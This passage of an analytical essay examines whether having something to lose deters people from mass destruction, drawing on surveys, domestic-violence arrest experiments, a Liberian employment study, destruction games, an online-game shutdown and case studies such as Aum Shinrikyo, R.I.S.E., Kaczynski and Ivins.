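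The researchers then tested an idea of the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one where it kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 80 percent to 100 percent was much worse than the step from no deaths to 80 percent, because it also destroys the whole future. Among the British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent agreed. The rest thought the first step, from no deaths to 80 percent, was worse. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and death.

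This counts somewhat against the claim that people reject mass destruction because they benefit from the world as it is. Most participants seem to object to extinction for the same reason they object to any massacre. But expectations about the future also mattered. Americans who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). When British participants read that the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia, the share who agreed with Parfit rose to 77 percent. These questions were about humanity's future, though, not participants' own jobs or families.

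Of 99 Oxford students, 34 did not rank the outcomes in the expected order. Some may have misread the instructions, but mistakes can't be the only reason, because the share fell from 34 percent to 15 percent among students who had read about the utopia. A few may have thought that life for the last 20 percent would be worse than no life at all. It would be wrong to count any of these students as would-be destroyers.

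In a more recent poll, YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), about 560 American adults imagined that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only the people who pressed red survive. In May 2026, 64 percent chose blue, 19 percent chose red and 17 percent weren't sure. The poll doesn't measure whether people would let others die, though it may appear to.

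Pressing red guarantees your own survival, and if everyone pressed red, everyone would live. Pressing blue means risking your life to protect other people who might press blue. The poll therefore measures how many people say they would take a personal risk so that everyone survives. Someone who hated humanity would probably press red, hoping that almost half the world would press blue and die. A cautious parent who wanted to be sure of coming home would probably press red too, and the poll can't distinguish between them.

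The 64 percent is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that many people don't think only of themselves, although no one's life was at stake when they answered. The poll also shows that a trivial detail can change people's answers. The other half of the sample answered the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. The overall result was similar, with 62 percent for yellow and 24 percent for purple. But 63 percent of Republicans in this half chose yellow, while only 49 percent in the first half chose blue, the colour of the Democratic Party.

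### Why surveys can't find one person in a million

Suppose a pollster asked 1,500 people whether they would end humanity, and every one of them said no. If the true rate were 0.2 percent, the chance of getting no "yes" answers would be 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the poll would rule out only rates above 0.2 percent. A rate of 0.2 percent is 2,000 times one in a million, and would allow for 16 million willing people in the world.

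To rule out rates above one in a million in the same way, the pollster would have to ask 3 million people and hear no from all of them. That would never happen, because some people always click the wrong answer or say yes as a joke. If 1 percent of the 3 million chose between yes and no at random, they would give about 15,000 false "yes" answers, compared with three real ones at a true rate of one in a million.

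One percent is a realistic figure. Bertrams and Krispenz ran their survey on a platform with a good reputation, and the eight people who were caught or owned up were about 1 percent of everyone who opened it. The attention check asked people to choose a particular answer out of five, so someone clicking at random would have passed it one time in five.

Better checks help, but not enough. If the pollster asked ten yes-or-no questions and counted only people who gave the destructive answer to all ten, the 30,000 random clickers would shrink to about 29, still ten times the number of real cases. People who are joking can answer consistently, so they would pass the check. If one person in 100,000 kept up the joke, that would add another 30.

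Subtracting an estimate of the false answers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose only one person in 10,000 answered at random, and the pollster somehow knew this. The expected number of false answers to a single question would be 150, but chance would typically move that number up or down by about 12, so the pollster couldn't detect three real cases.

Other errors make survey estimates too low. Someone seriously planning an attack has good reason to answer no or not to take part. Wintemute and colleagues' sample represents adults outside institutions, so it leaves out prisoners. The people who didn't respond were also younger on average than those who did, and young people are more likely than older people to support political violence.

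A few false answers don't much weaken the claim that most people don't want mass destruction, because large majorities reject nearly every destructive statement that researchers have tried. But Bostrom's argument concerns one person in a million. Even if all of these people belonged to the High Chaos group, and that group made up only 3 percent of the population, they would be one in 30,000 of its members. The surveys would look the same if such people became ten times as common, or one in 3,000 members.

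## Whether having something to lose holds people back

Most people reject mass destruction in surveys, but the surveys don't establish whether their jobs, families and plans contribute to that view. Testing this requires comparing people who have different amounts to lose or, better, changing how much people have to lose and observing what they do. Researchers can't run that experiment on the end of civilization, but they have done something similar with domestic violence, illegal mining, mercenary work and small sums of money. One group also studied a computer game whose players knew their world was about to disappear.

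### Joe and Jim

Criminologists have discussed this idea since at least the 1950s. In *Social Disorganization and Stake in Conformity*, the sociologist Toby (1957) asked why a country as rich as the United States had so many young thieves, hardly any of whom were hungry or cold. The usual answer was that parents and neighbours in the slums had too many troubles of their own to keep the young in order. Toby thought this explained why one neighbourhood had more crime than another, but not "why Joe becomes a hoodlum and Jim does not".

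He assumed that both boys feel tempted but differ in what they would lose by giving in, which he called their "stake in conformity". A middle-class boy has a comfortable home, his teachers' approval, and a good chance of going to college and having a career. Burglary would put all of that at risk. A boy who is failing at school and whom adults already dislike has much less to lose.

Toby proposed this explanation without testing it, and he noticed some complications. A boy needs a bigger stake to stay honest in a slum than in a suburb, because his friends in the slum may admire him for stealing. Once he depends on the gang's approval, he steals to keep it, so having something to lose can also push people towards crime. Having little to lose also wasn't enough to make most boys criminals, since even in the worst areas no more than a fifth of young people came before the juvenile courts in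 a year.

Later theorists separated having something to lose from other things that keep people out of trouble. UMSL's *Social Disorganization*, a set of university lecture notes, lists it as "commitment", alongside "attachment" to people you don't want to let down, moral belief, and being busy. The dependence argument relies only on commitment. A married man with a job probably has more of all four than a single man without one, so comparing their behaviour can't show which of the four matters.

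### Arrests in Milwaukee

Between April 1987 and August 1988, police in Milwaukee responded to 1,200 cases of minor domestic violence with a normal arrest, a short arrest or only a warning, chosen at random. A normal arrest meant about eleven hours in custody, and a short one about three. As Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues (1992) explain in *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers*, an officer at the scene contacted a research office, where someone opened a sealed envelope containing the assigned response. Nine in ten suspects were men, and 55 percent were unemployed.

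The researchers then counted how often police reported new violence by the same suspects. These are the yearly numbers of reports for every 100 suspects:

| Suspects | Normal arrest | Short arrest | Warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| Unemployed | 75 | 84 | 52 |

Compared with a warning, a normal arrest led to 16 percent fewer reports about suspects with jobs and 44 percent more about suspects without jobs. Most of the jobs were modest, such as security guard, grocery cashier and car wash attendant, so people apparently don't need a lot to lose for it to matter.

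The last column gives the dependence argument less support. Among suspects who received only a warning, those with jobs had slightly more new reports than those without. The gap may well be due to chance, but it gives no sign that a job by itself made anyone less violent. Having a job seems to have mattered only after an arrest showed the men that they could lose it. This fits the earlier point that a future restrains people only if they expect the act to take it from them. An attacker who expected to escape the disaster would be more like the men who were only warned.

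The experiment randomized arrest but not employment, so employed men may also have differed from unemployed men in temperament or in how much they drank. Sherman and colleagues allowed for race, education, marriage and earlier reports of violence, and the difference between employed and unemployed suspects still looked too large to be due to chance. But their statistical method may have made them too confident, because it works badly when a few people account for a very large share of the incidents. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, who later pooled 4,032 incidents from Milwaukee and four similar experiments, tried the same method and rejected it for this reason.

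In the pooled data, arrest reduced repeat violence modestly on average and did not increase it later. Employed suspects were less likely to reoffend in four of the five analyses, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. These analyses compare employed with unemployed suspects in general, so they don't show whether arrest affects the two groups differently. Sherman and colleagues did find a similar pattern in Omaha, where 19 percent of employed suspects offended again after an arrest, compared with 28 percent of those police didn't arrest. For unemployed suspects, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. But Garner, Fagan and Maxwell (1995), in *Published Findings from the Spouse Assault Replication Program*, complained that reports on these experiments had used inconsistent methods and had reached different conclusions about whether arrest deters violence, has no effect or makes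 it worse.

Together, the experiments are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that punishment works better on people with something to lose. They concern men who mostly hit someone in anger. A person who spends a year preparing a germ has far more time to think about what they would lose, so having something to lose might deter them more. But anyone still working on the germ after a year has presumably thought about the loss and decided to go on.

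### Farming in Liberia

A better test would change how much people have to lose. Blattman and Annan (2016) did this in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion*, a study of 1,123 men in Liberia whom an aid organization considered a high risk to security a few years after the country's civil wars. More than 70 percent had fought, and nearly half made some of their living from illegal work such as unlicensed mining or logging. 640 of the men, chosen at random, could join a farming programme. It offered three to four months of training at a residential camp, with counselling and literacy classes, followed by about $125 worth of tools and supplies.

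J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia* reports that fourteen months after the programme, men with a place on it spent about three more hours a week farming than the comparison group. They also spent 18 percent less time on illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping, which took up almost 16 hours of the comparison group's week. They were no less likely to do some illegal work, so most of them cut down rather than stopped.

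During the study, a war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters came looking for Liberian fighters. Few men in either group showed much interest. The men in the programme took part in about 20 percent fewer recruitment activities, such as meetings, and were 40 percent less likely to say they would go and fight for $1,000.

The most relevant result came from a supply problem that left about a third of the trainees without some of their tools. The organization promised them cash later instead. These men did 32 percent less illegal work than the comparison group, while the men who had received everything on time did 15 percent less. The men who were waiting also farmed less than the others, so time spent farming doesn't explain the difference. J-PAL suggests that they didn't want to leave the village and risk missing the payment. The risk of losing a future payment seems to have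 restrained the men more than having already received the full benefit.

This is the dependence argument on a small scale, and it worked even though the programme had no effect on the men's attitudes towards violence or democracy. But the final survey took place before the organization paid out the cash, so the study can't show whether these men went back to the mines afterwards. Also, supply problems, not a lottery, decided who had to wait.

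The men wanted to earn a living, and farming was another way to do that. A mercenary who can earn enough at home has no reason to go to war. But someone who wants to destroy society for its own sake can't get that from farming, so for them the programme could only have raised V, what they expected from the world continuing.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have tried to isolate that attraction in the laboratory. In 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published an experiment in which small groups of people won money by betting, and some received extra money arbitrarily. Each player could then secretly "burn" other players' money by giving up some of their own. A majority did so, although a player who cared only about their own winnings would never burn anything.

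Burning cost between 2 and 25 cents for each dollar destroyed. People burned less at higher prices, but the amount mostly fell by a smaller percentage than the price rose. Many burners, especially those who had received less, seemed to care whether the other players deserved their money. This concern is a little like the resentment that researchers have linked to the Need for Chaos, though the players faced a specific inequality rather than holding a grievance against society.

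In Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's "joy of destruction" game, published in 2009, two players with equal earnings could each destroy the other's money but gained nothing by it. Players rarely destroyed anything when the victim could tell who was responsible. When random losses hid what they had done, they chose to destroy money in almost 40 percent of decisions.

In a simpler version that Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann published in 2011, each player could give up one unit of money to destroy five of the other's ten. About 11 percent did so when the victim would know it was deliberate, and about 26 percent did when the loss could also have been bad luck. The players met only once, anonymously, so the victim couldn't take revenge in either case. More than half of those who would otherwise have destroyed the money apparently held back because they didn't want the other person to know what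 they had done.

In these games, some ordinary people pay to hurt a stranger, and more do so when they can hide it. This weakens the case that concern for reputation would restrain a biological attacker, since an outbreak can look natural. But hiding the attack wouldn't protect the attacker's own stake in the world.

The sums were small, and players may have treated destruction as part of the game because the experimenters had given them a button for it. Burning a stranger's ten dollars also leaves the burner's job, home and friends intact, so the games measure how people behave when V has little effect on the decision. They can't show how many people would keep burning money if each dollar burned also put their own future at risk.

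### A world about to be erased

Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, studied the opposite situation, in which people still live in a world but know it has no future. Their setting was ArcheAge, a Korean online game in which thousands of players share a medieval fantasy world where they can farm, build houses, trade, form alliances and fight. Before its release, the company behind the game tested it for about eleven weeks in the winter of 2011 to 2012, then deleted every character and everything the players owned. The researchers had a record of essentially everything that 81,174 players did during the test, about 275 million entries.

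The title refers to a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow. The players, by contrast, did far less of the work that pays off later, such as completing quests and raising their characters' levels, on their last day.

They didn't start destroying things either, and there was no general outbreak of violence. They sent one another more messages, exchanged more goods and formed more small groups, and the mood of their public conversations stayed steady or improved slightly.

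A few players did become more violent. The game allows fighting between enemy peoples, but it treats killing one of your own people as murder and punishes it. In the last two weeks, 334 players committed at least one murder. They made up 0.4 percent of everyone who took part in the test, and a larger share of those still playing, since many had left by then. When the researchers sorted the 334 by behaviour, they found that one group murdered far more often as the end approached, while others had been killing people all along.

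If fear of losing their characters had been the main thing keeping players peaceful, many more would probably have attacked each other once they were going to lose those characters anyway. Most didn't, which suggests that other things restrained them, such as habit, friendship or a dislike of killing. This means people are less dangerous than the dependence argument would predict, but for reasons that aren't part of it.

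Murder was among the ten activities that increased most clearly on the last day of players who quit early, but it ranked 48th for players who stayed to the end. Both groups were about to lose their characters' futures, but the game would continue after the early quitters left, while it ended for all the remaining players at once. Kang and colleagues think the early quitters had lost their attachment to the game. Hostile players may also have been more likely to quit because they got bored or fell out with people, and would have behaved badly in any case.

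The end of the game hardly affected what players had to lose in real life. Everyone still had a job or a school to go to in the morning, and the killing hurt nobody. There had been three earlier tests and another was to follow, so players could expect to meet again. The company was going to erase the world anyway, so nobody could get satisfaction from ending it. The study is better evidence about people who believe civilization is already doomed than about people who might want to destroy it. Most people who believe it is doomed would probably give up on long-term plans and spend time with their friends. But if the same share of the world's adults turned violent as in the game, that would be more than 20 million people.

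### Terrorists with good prospects

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found little sign that terrorists are poorer or less educated than their neighbours. We would expect them to be both if a stake in society protected against terrorism as Toby thought it protected against burglary. In opinion polls in the West Bank and Gaza, support for violent attacks on Israeli targets was no lower among people with more education or a higher standard of living. Krueger and Malečková also reviewed research on hate crimes and found that these crimes were largely unrelated to economic conditions.

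Krueger and Malečková's main evidence came from the biographies of 129 members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, who died in action. About 28 percent came from poor families, compared with 33 percent of the Lebanese population, and 47 percent had at least some secondary education, compared with 38 percent of the population. Attackers on the other side of the conflict also seem to have been relatively well off. *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková 2002), an earlier version of the work, reports that the Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations.

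Older studies had found much the same. E-International Relations cites a 1977 survey in which most terrorists came from middle-class backgrounds, and interviews published in 1980 in which Islamists in Egyptian prisons were well above the average for their generation. NBER's *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism* quotes the two economists' conclusion that any link between poverty, education and terrorism is "indirect, complicated, and probably quite weak".

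These findings make it hard to believe that a good education and a decent income are enough to keep people out of terrorism. But they don't prove that having something to lose makes no difference, because terrorist groups choose their members, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in 2005. A town might have 10,000 poor adults, of whom one in 100 would volunteer for a terrorist group, and 10,000 better-off adults, of whom one in 500 would. That makes 100 poor volunteers and 20 better-off ones. If the group needs 20 people and prefers educated recruits, it may take only the better-off volunteers, even though being better off made people five times less likely to volunteer.

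Some later evidence fits this explanation. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor reported in 2012 that when unemployment rose in the Palestinian territories, groups there could recruit better-educated and more experienced suicide attackers, who attacked more important targets. Good jobs had presumably been keeping some of these people from joining. Alexander Lee found in 2011 that violent nationalists in colonial Bengal were better off than most Bengalis but poorer than nationalists who stayed peaceful. Poor people may rarely become terrorists because they have little time or education for politics of any kind. Among people who do take part in politics, those with less to lose may still be more likely to turn violent.

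So the later work gives some support to the idea that prospects affect who joins. But it gives little reason to expect that better prospects would reduce attacks, because a group that can choose among volunteers will take the most capable. In the imaginary town, better prospects for the poor could cut the number of poor volunteers from 100 to 50 without preventing any attacks.

### Ideology and despair

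Having something to lose restrains ordinary offenders because what they want is modest. An illegal miner wants money, and a robbery or a fight is rarely worth more than a job. Fanatics may value their cause far more than any job. Benmelech and colleagues' findings suggest that good jobs can stop some of these people from joining a violent group. Once they have joined, the group may give them friends, status and a purpose, as Toby's gangs did. They then have a great deal to lose by leaving, and a better job may come too late.

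People in despair should in theory be easier to restrain, since a job alone was enough to stop the isolated person in the earlier example. The Liberian study offers some hope, since men with poor prospects changed their behaviour for a fairly small payment. But those men had come for training and wanted to earn money. Someone who has given up may not come, or may not care about the payment.

Threatening people in despair looks much less promising. In Milwaukee, arrest was followed by more violence among the unemployed. In an account published by AAPSS, an American academy of social scientists, Sherman says this result led him to develop "defiance theory", the idea that punishment can increase crime among people with weak ties to society. If he is right, harsh measures against isolated people who seem dangerous could make some of them more dangerous.

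Even a fairly strong effect on individuals might not make the world much safer. Among employed suspects in Milwaukee, the largest reduction was in the share with any new report within six months, which was 38.5 percent lower after a short arrest than after a warning. If better prospects reduced the number of willing mass killers by the same proportion, which is optimistic, Bostrom's 8,000 would fall to about 4,900.

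As with halving the residual, this would help most while few of them could get a weapon. If we otherwise expected 0.8 people in the world to be both willing and able, the chance that there is at least one would fall from 55 percent to 39 percent. If we otherwise expected eight, the chance would stay above 99 percent.

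## What past attackers and would-be destroyers were like

Burglars, mercenaries and most militants have goals that don't involve destroying the world. A few people have wanted the world destroyed or most people dead, and some of them have killed. Examining what these people had to lose tests the dependence argument more directly, but there are too few of them to test it very well.

### Who would press the button

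Torres sorts possible destroyers by asking who would press a "doomsday button" if one existed. The list includes superintelligent machines and rogue states, but Torres doubts that a state would cause extinction on purpose, because states want territory to rule. The people who might press the button are religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grudge or delusion.

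The religious terrorists who worry Torres most believe they are fighting the last battle in history. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of research on who might cause a global catastrophe, gives the example of James Ellison, who led the American militia The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord. Ellison thought Christ would return only after a race war, so he believed starting one would bring him back sooner.

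Members of other apocalyptic groups have killed themselves rather than outsiders. In March 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they expected to board a spacecraft following a comet. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. This is mildly reassuring about extinction, but less so about Bostrom's lower threshold.

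Some radical environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without us. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would press a button and sacrifice himself "without hesitating" if it meant millions of people would die. Most people with such views are peaceful. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, rejects violence and coercion. James Lee was an exception. In 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters and demanded programmes that would discourage people from having babies. Police snipers shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone.

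Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic actors are potentially the most numerous. Examples include Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999. They had also planted bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed. Another is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had a long dispute with his town over zoning. In 2004 he spent more than two hours knocking down buildings with a bulldozer he had armoured, killing no one, and then shot himself.

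Torres asks what such people would have done if they had hated the whole world and had the means to destroy it. The question is fair for Harris, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. But it assumes too much about Heemeyer, who seems to have taken care not to hurt anyone and whose hatred of his local council did not amount to hatred of civilization.

Torres also discusses negative utilitarians, who think the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to imply we should kill everybody painlessly, since the dead don't suffer. When Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote, they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the idea.

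### Motives and aims

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) revised this scheme, which had sorted people by who they were and why they might act. The new version adds their goals, which can be to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction.

To judge the dependence argument, it helps to know attackers' aims as well as their motives, because people with the same motive can have very different aims. One environmentalist may want everybody dead, while another wants a few thousand people to live as hunters. Only the second can expect to survive if he succeeds. He might even count a better life after the collapse as a gain in the comparison W > V + c, so V, the value of the world continuing, would do little to deter him.

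Labels like "apocalyptic terrorist" can also mislead. FJehn describes a 2020 paper in which Meggitt warns that using the label too freely produces false positives. Members of groups such as the Islamic State argue among themselves about the end of the world, and their leaders talk about it more when it helps with recruitment. Someone who reads only the propaganda will overestimate how many people are willing to destroy everything.

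In a 2023 chapter, Torres also takes up a question from Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom" about who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Kemp names large institutions such as armed forces, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms, most of which have no wish to ruin the world. Torres thinks we should study both these institutions and the people who would destroy the world if they could. FJehn goes further and considers the threat from terrorists tiny in comparison. That may well be true today, but mainly because terrorists can do so little.

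### Could terrorists destroy humanity?

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who specialize in terrorism with unconventional weapons, conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse of civilization is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They conclude this even though, like Bostrom, they think it almost certain that among 8 billion people at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity.

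They are more reassured by how hard it would be for one person to kill everybody. A group would find it much easier, but nearly all its members would need the same extreme motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, and few of them would help a brother or girlfriend kill everybody. Only a shared ideology seems likely to hold such a group together, and few ideologies have the end of the world as a goal.

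Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered germs are the only existing weapons that could even plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity on their own. Terrorists who obtained one nuclear bomb could not obtain enough of them to do so. They might try to trick nuclear states into fighting each other, but the outcome would depend on how frightened leaders reacted. Some experts think the technical obstacles to making such germs will persist, while others think new biological tools are steadily removing them.

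Terrorists could also sabotage an attempt to prevent some other disaster. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, one person inside the space agency might be able to ruin the mission to deflect it. Sabotage like this would take much less skill than making a plague, but it would work only if a disaster were already on its way.

An ordinary terrorist attack might also make humanity less safe by accident. Suppose a group uses a germ to kill a few thousand people, and frightened governments ban research that scientists later need to stop a natural pandemic. The attackers might have wanted only a change of government, and would not have foreseen the danger.

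Kallenborn and Ackerman describe their ratings of these risks as preliminary and give no numerical probability. They also expect that technology could lower the barriers considerably. Since they believe that the motive already exists but the ability doesn't, their conclusion mostly supports the view that mass destruction is hard, and gives little support to the view that dependence protects us.

A model by Sandberg and Nelson, which FJehn summarizes, helps explain why. A biological attacker has to complete a long series of steps without failing or getting caught. Suppose there are ten steps, and a lone attacker has a 50 percent chance at each while a well-funded institution has a 90 percent chance. The lone attacker succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the institution about once in three. It would take roughly 350 lone attackers to equal one such institution. If easier steps raised the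 lone attacker's chance at each to 80 percent, three or four would be enough.

### Five cases

The five cases in the table differ in almost every respect. They are well known and varied, but they are not a representative sample.

| Case | What they had to lose | Did they expect to survive? | What they wanted afterwards | Harm intended | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japanese cult, 1995 | Money, professional careers, thousands of followers | Yes | Power in a rebuilt Japan | Mass killing, and perhaps a world war | 13 dead and thousands injured in the Tokyo subway |
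| R.I.S.E., Chicago students, 1972 | College places and their freedom | Yes | A planet repopulated by a small group | The death of nearly everyone | None |
| Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", 1978–1995 | Little, after he gave up a university career | Yes | Life without modern technology | Deaths of chosen victims, and eventually the collapse of industrial society | 3 dead, 23 injured |
| Bruce Ivins, anthrax researcher, 2001 (guilt disputed) | A career, a wife and two children | Probably, if guilty | Support for his vaccine work, according to investigators | Unclear, since some letters told people to take antibiotics | 5 dead, 17 ill |
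| Guy Edward Bartkus, Palm Springs bomber, 2025 | Apparently little that he valued | No | An end to births, or to life | Destruction of a fertility clinic | 4 injured, and his own death |

Ivins, who worked at a US Army laboratory, killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him with mailing the anthrax letters. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone, but some of his colleagues never believed it. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax had come from. No court heard the case, so any account of his motive depends on the investigators being right.

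### Attackers with a lot to lose

If investigators were right about Ivins, his case is a serious problem for the idea that expertise makes people less dangerous. He had spent decades acquiring the kind of stake that is supposed to restrain an expert. They even thought he acted to protect that stake, because the vaccine programme he had worked on for much of his career was in trouble and an anthrax scare would show how badly the country needed it.

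Aum Shinrikyo's members also had plenty to lose. One of the men who released the nerve gas in the subway was a heart surgeon, and Asahara Shoko, who founded and led the cult, had run for parliament. Japanese courts later found that Asahara had ordered the attack largely to disrupt a police raid he expected within days. He killed people to protect his organization, which, like the surgeon's career, depended on the world continuing. Having something to lose can therefore push someone towards violence when violence looks like the way to protect it, even if they don't need the world to end.

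A broader survey suggests that professional training has often helped attackers. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998, later updated to the end of 2000) identifies 180 confirmed cases in which criminals or terrorists used, obtained, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. Carus could judge the culprits' expertise in 59 of these. In 23 cases they had medical or scientific training, and 16 of those involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate or equivalent training. In the other 36 they had no known expertise, and there is evidence in only six of those 36 that they obtained an agent.

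One of the physicians was a Japanese bacteriologist called Suzuki, who infected at least 66 people before police arrested him in 1966. Evidently a medical career doesn't always prevent such crimes, but 16 known cases in a century is a very low rate among many millions of doctors and scientists. Most of the trained culprits were ordinary criminals, and Carus classified only four of the 23 cases as terrorism.

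Lists of attackers also leave out the people most relevant to the dependence argument, those who considered an attack and gave it up because of what they would lose. Suppose 900 people with families and 100 isolated people seriously consider mass murder, and 10 from each group go ahead. Half of the attackers would have families, so families would seem to make no difference, even though people with families were nine times less likely to attack. The cases of Ivins and Aum prove that having something to lose doesn't always stop an attack, but we can't infer from them how often it does.

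Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician who taught at Berkeley, resigned in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana. By his first bombing in 1978, he had no career and few ties. He seems to fit the description of an isolated person with a low V, but he had given up his stake in the world himself, at least partly because he already hated modern society. If the hatred came first, a better job would have been one more thing for him to give up. People who come to despise the world often stop investing in it, so we should expect attackers to have little to lose even if having little to lose doesn't cause attacks.

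### Inheriting the world

Accounts of Aum's aims disagree about who would start the apocalypse. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, the cult hoped to set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Asahara expected to emerge afterward as a new Christ. According to FJehn, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and that they wanted to be among the people who survived it, rebuilt the world and held power in Japan.

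Cult members who talked to a sociologist after a mass poisoning, some of them in jail, had good reason to make their plans sound less murderous. But on both accounts, they expected to survive. Torres reports that the cult taught its members they would be among the few survivors. Someone who believes this has very little to lose from the end of the world, since he expects to trade an ordinary life for a very important one.

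R.I.S.E. had the same hope but much less money. Its founders were Allen Schwander, who was 19, and Steven Pera, who was 18 and had dropped all his college courses except biology. They planned to vaccinate their own members and then poison Chicago's water supply with bacteria. The Illinois state's attorney said they wanted to create a new master race. Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a case study that found a more environmental motive in Schwander's six-page manifesto. The manifesto argued that humanity was destroying the planet and that only a select few should remain, by which Schwander meant eight couples.

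The plan could never have achieved this, because even killing everyone in Chicago, about 3.4 million people at the time, would have killed less than 0.1 percent of humanity. But according to Koerner's case study, the pair made something that could have done grave damage, and Chicago police thought they were within days of using it. The case is reassuring only in that they weren't competent enough to achieve their aim.

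Kaczynski would have been content to see people return to a Stone Age life, which he had been practising for in Montana, but he did not want to kill everybody. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that brought down industrial society. He would have lost the postal service, which he used to send his bombs, but little else that he cared about. Dependence restrains people only if they recognize it, and Kaczynski believed he could manage without most of what modern society provides.

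### People who no longer value their lives

Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 and died in the explosion. Mind Matters' *IVF Clinic Bomber Infected by Anti-Humanism* (2025), a hostile commentary, cites media descriptions of him as a "pro-mortalist", someone who thinks death is preferable to life, or an anti-natalist, someone who thinks nobody should have children. FJehn connects the bombing with a movement called "efilism" (from "life" spelled backwards). Efilism is close to negative utilitarianism, which had looked like a theoretical worry two years earlier.

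For someone who really believes that life is worse than death, V is negative. If W is 10, V is −20 and the burden of the attempt is 15, he acts, because 10 is more than −20 + 15. He would not act if V were zero. Showing him how much everyone would lose if society collapsed might encourage him, since he regards the loss as a benefit. The only part of the dependence argument that still applies to him is the practical burden of the attempt.

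However, Bartkus attacked one building, and we don't know whether he would have released a plague if he could. Many people who want to die, or who think it is wrong to have children, would never hurt anyone. His case shows only that someone with this kind of belief can be willing to kill and may not plan to survive.

### Who gave them away

R.I.S.E. existed for about two months. It had recruited seven or eight people when two of them, apparently alarmed by the plan, went to the police, who arrested the founders two days later. Roughly a quarter of the group had informed on it, whereas the earlier example about recruiting assumed that one person in 100 would refuse. The founders had offered members vaccination and a place in the new world, so going to the police was not obviously in the informers' interest. They may have doubted that the vaccine would work, or feared prison, but horror at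 the plan probably played a part.

Relatives have been good informers too. Kaczynski worked alone for 17 years, and investigators could not find him until newspapers published his manifesto in 1995 and his brother David recognized the ideas and the style. Carus reports that in 1992 the wife of a man in a Minnesota anti-tax group told officers that her husband had threatened her with a shotgun, and then took a container of poison to the sheriff's office.

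Aum is the worrying exception. Many trained people worked on its biological programme, yet Carus says the Japanese authorities learned of it only after the cult had collapsed and former members confessed. Aum had taught its followers to think of outsiders as doomed, and in 1989 it murdered a member who wanted to leave. Each helper had a chance to stop the project, as Kevin Kelly's argument requires, but the cult had made it more dangerous to do so.

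Some other attackers had no accomplice who could betray them, and others found someone willing to help. If Ivins was guilty, he seems to have acted alone. In the Palm Springs case, federal prosecutors accused another man of supplying Bartkus with bomb materials, but the accused man died in custody before trial. People with extreme beliefs are rare in any one town, but the internet makes it easier for them to find each other.

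### What the quiet record proves

Nobody has yet deliberately killed anything like 15 percent of humanity. How much this proves depends mainly on how many people could have done it.

Sotos's formula puts the chance of y quiet years at (1 − P)^(Ey), for E capable people who each have a yearly probability P of a successful attack. For small P this is close to e^(−EPy), which falls to 5 percent when EPy is about 3. A value of P above

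3/(E × y)

would have made such a quiet record less than 5 percent likely, and this is the usual 95 percent upper bound when nothing has happened.

Suppose all 180,000 biologists in Sotos's main example had been truly capable for ten years. Those 1.8 million person-years without an attack would rule out only rates above about 1.7 in a million per person per year. Sotos's own guess of one in a million would still be possible, with about a 17 percent chance of producing no attacks in ten years. If only 1,000 people had been capable, the bound would be 3 in 10,000, and with ten people it would be 3 percent. If nobody has been capable yet, the record contains no information about how capable people behave.

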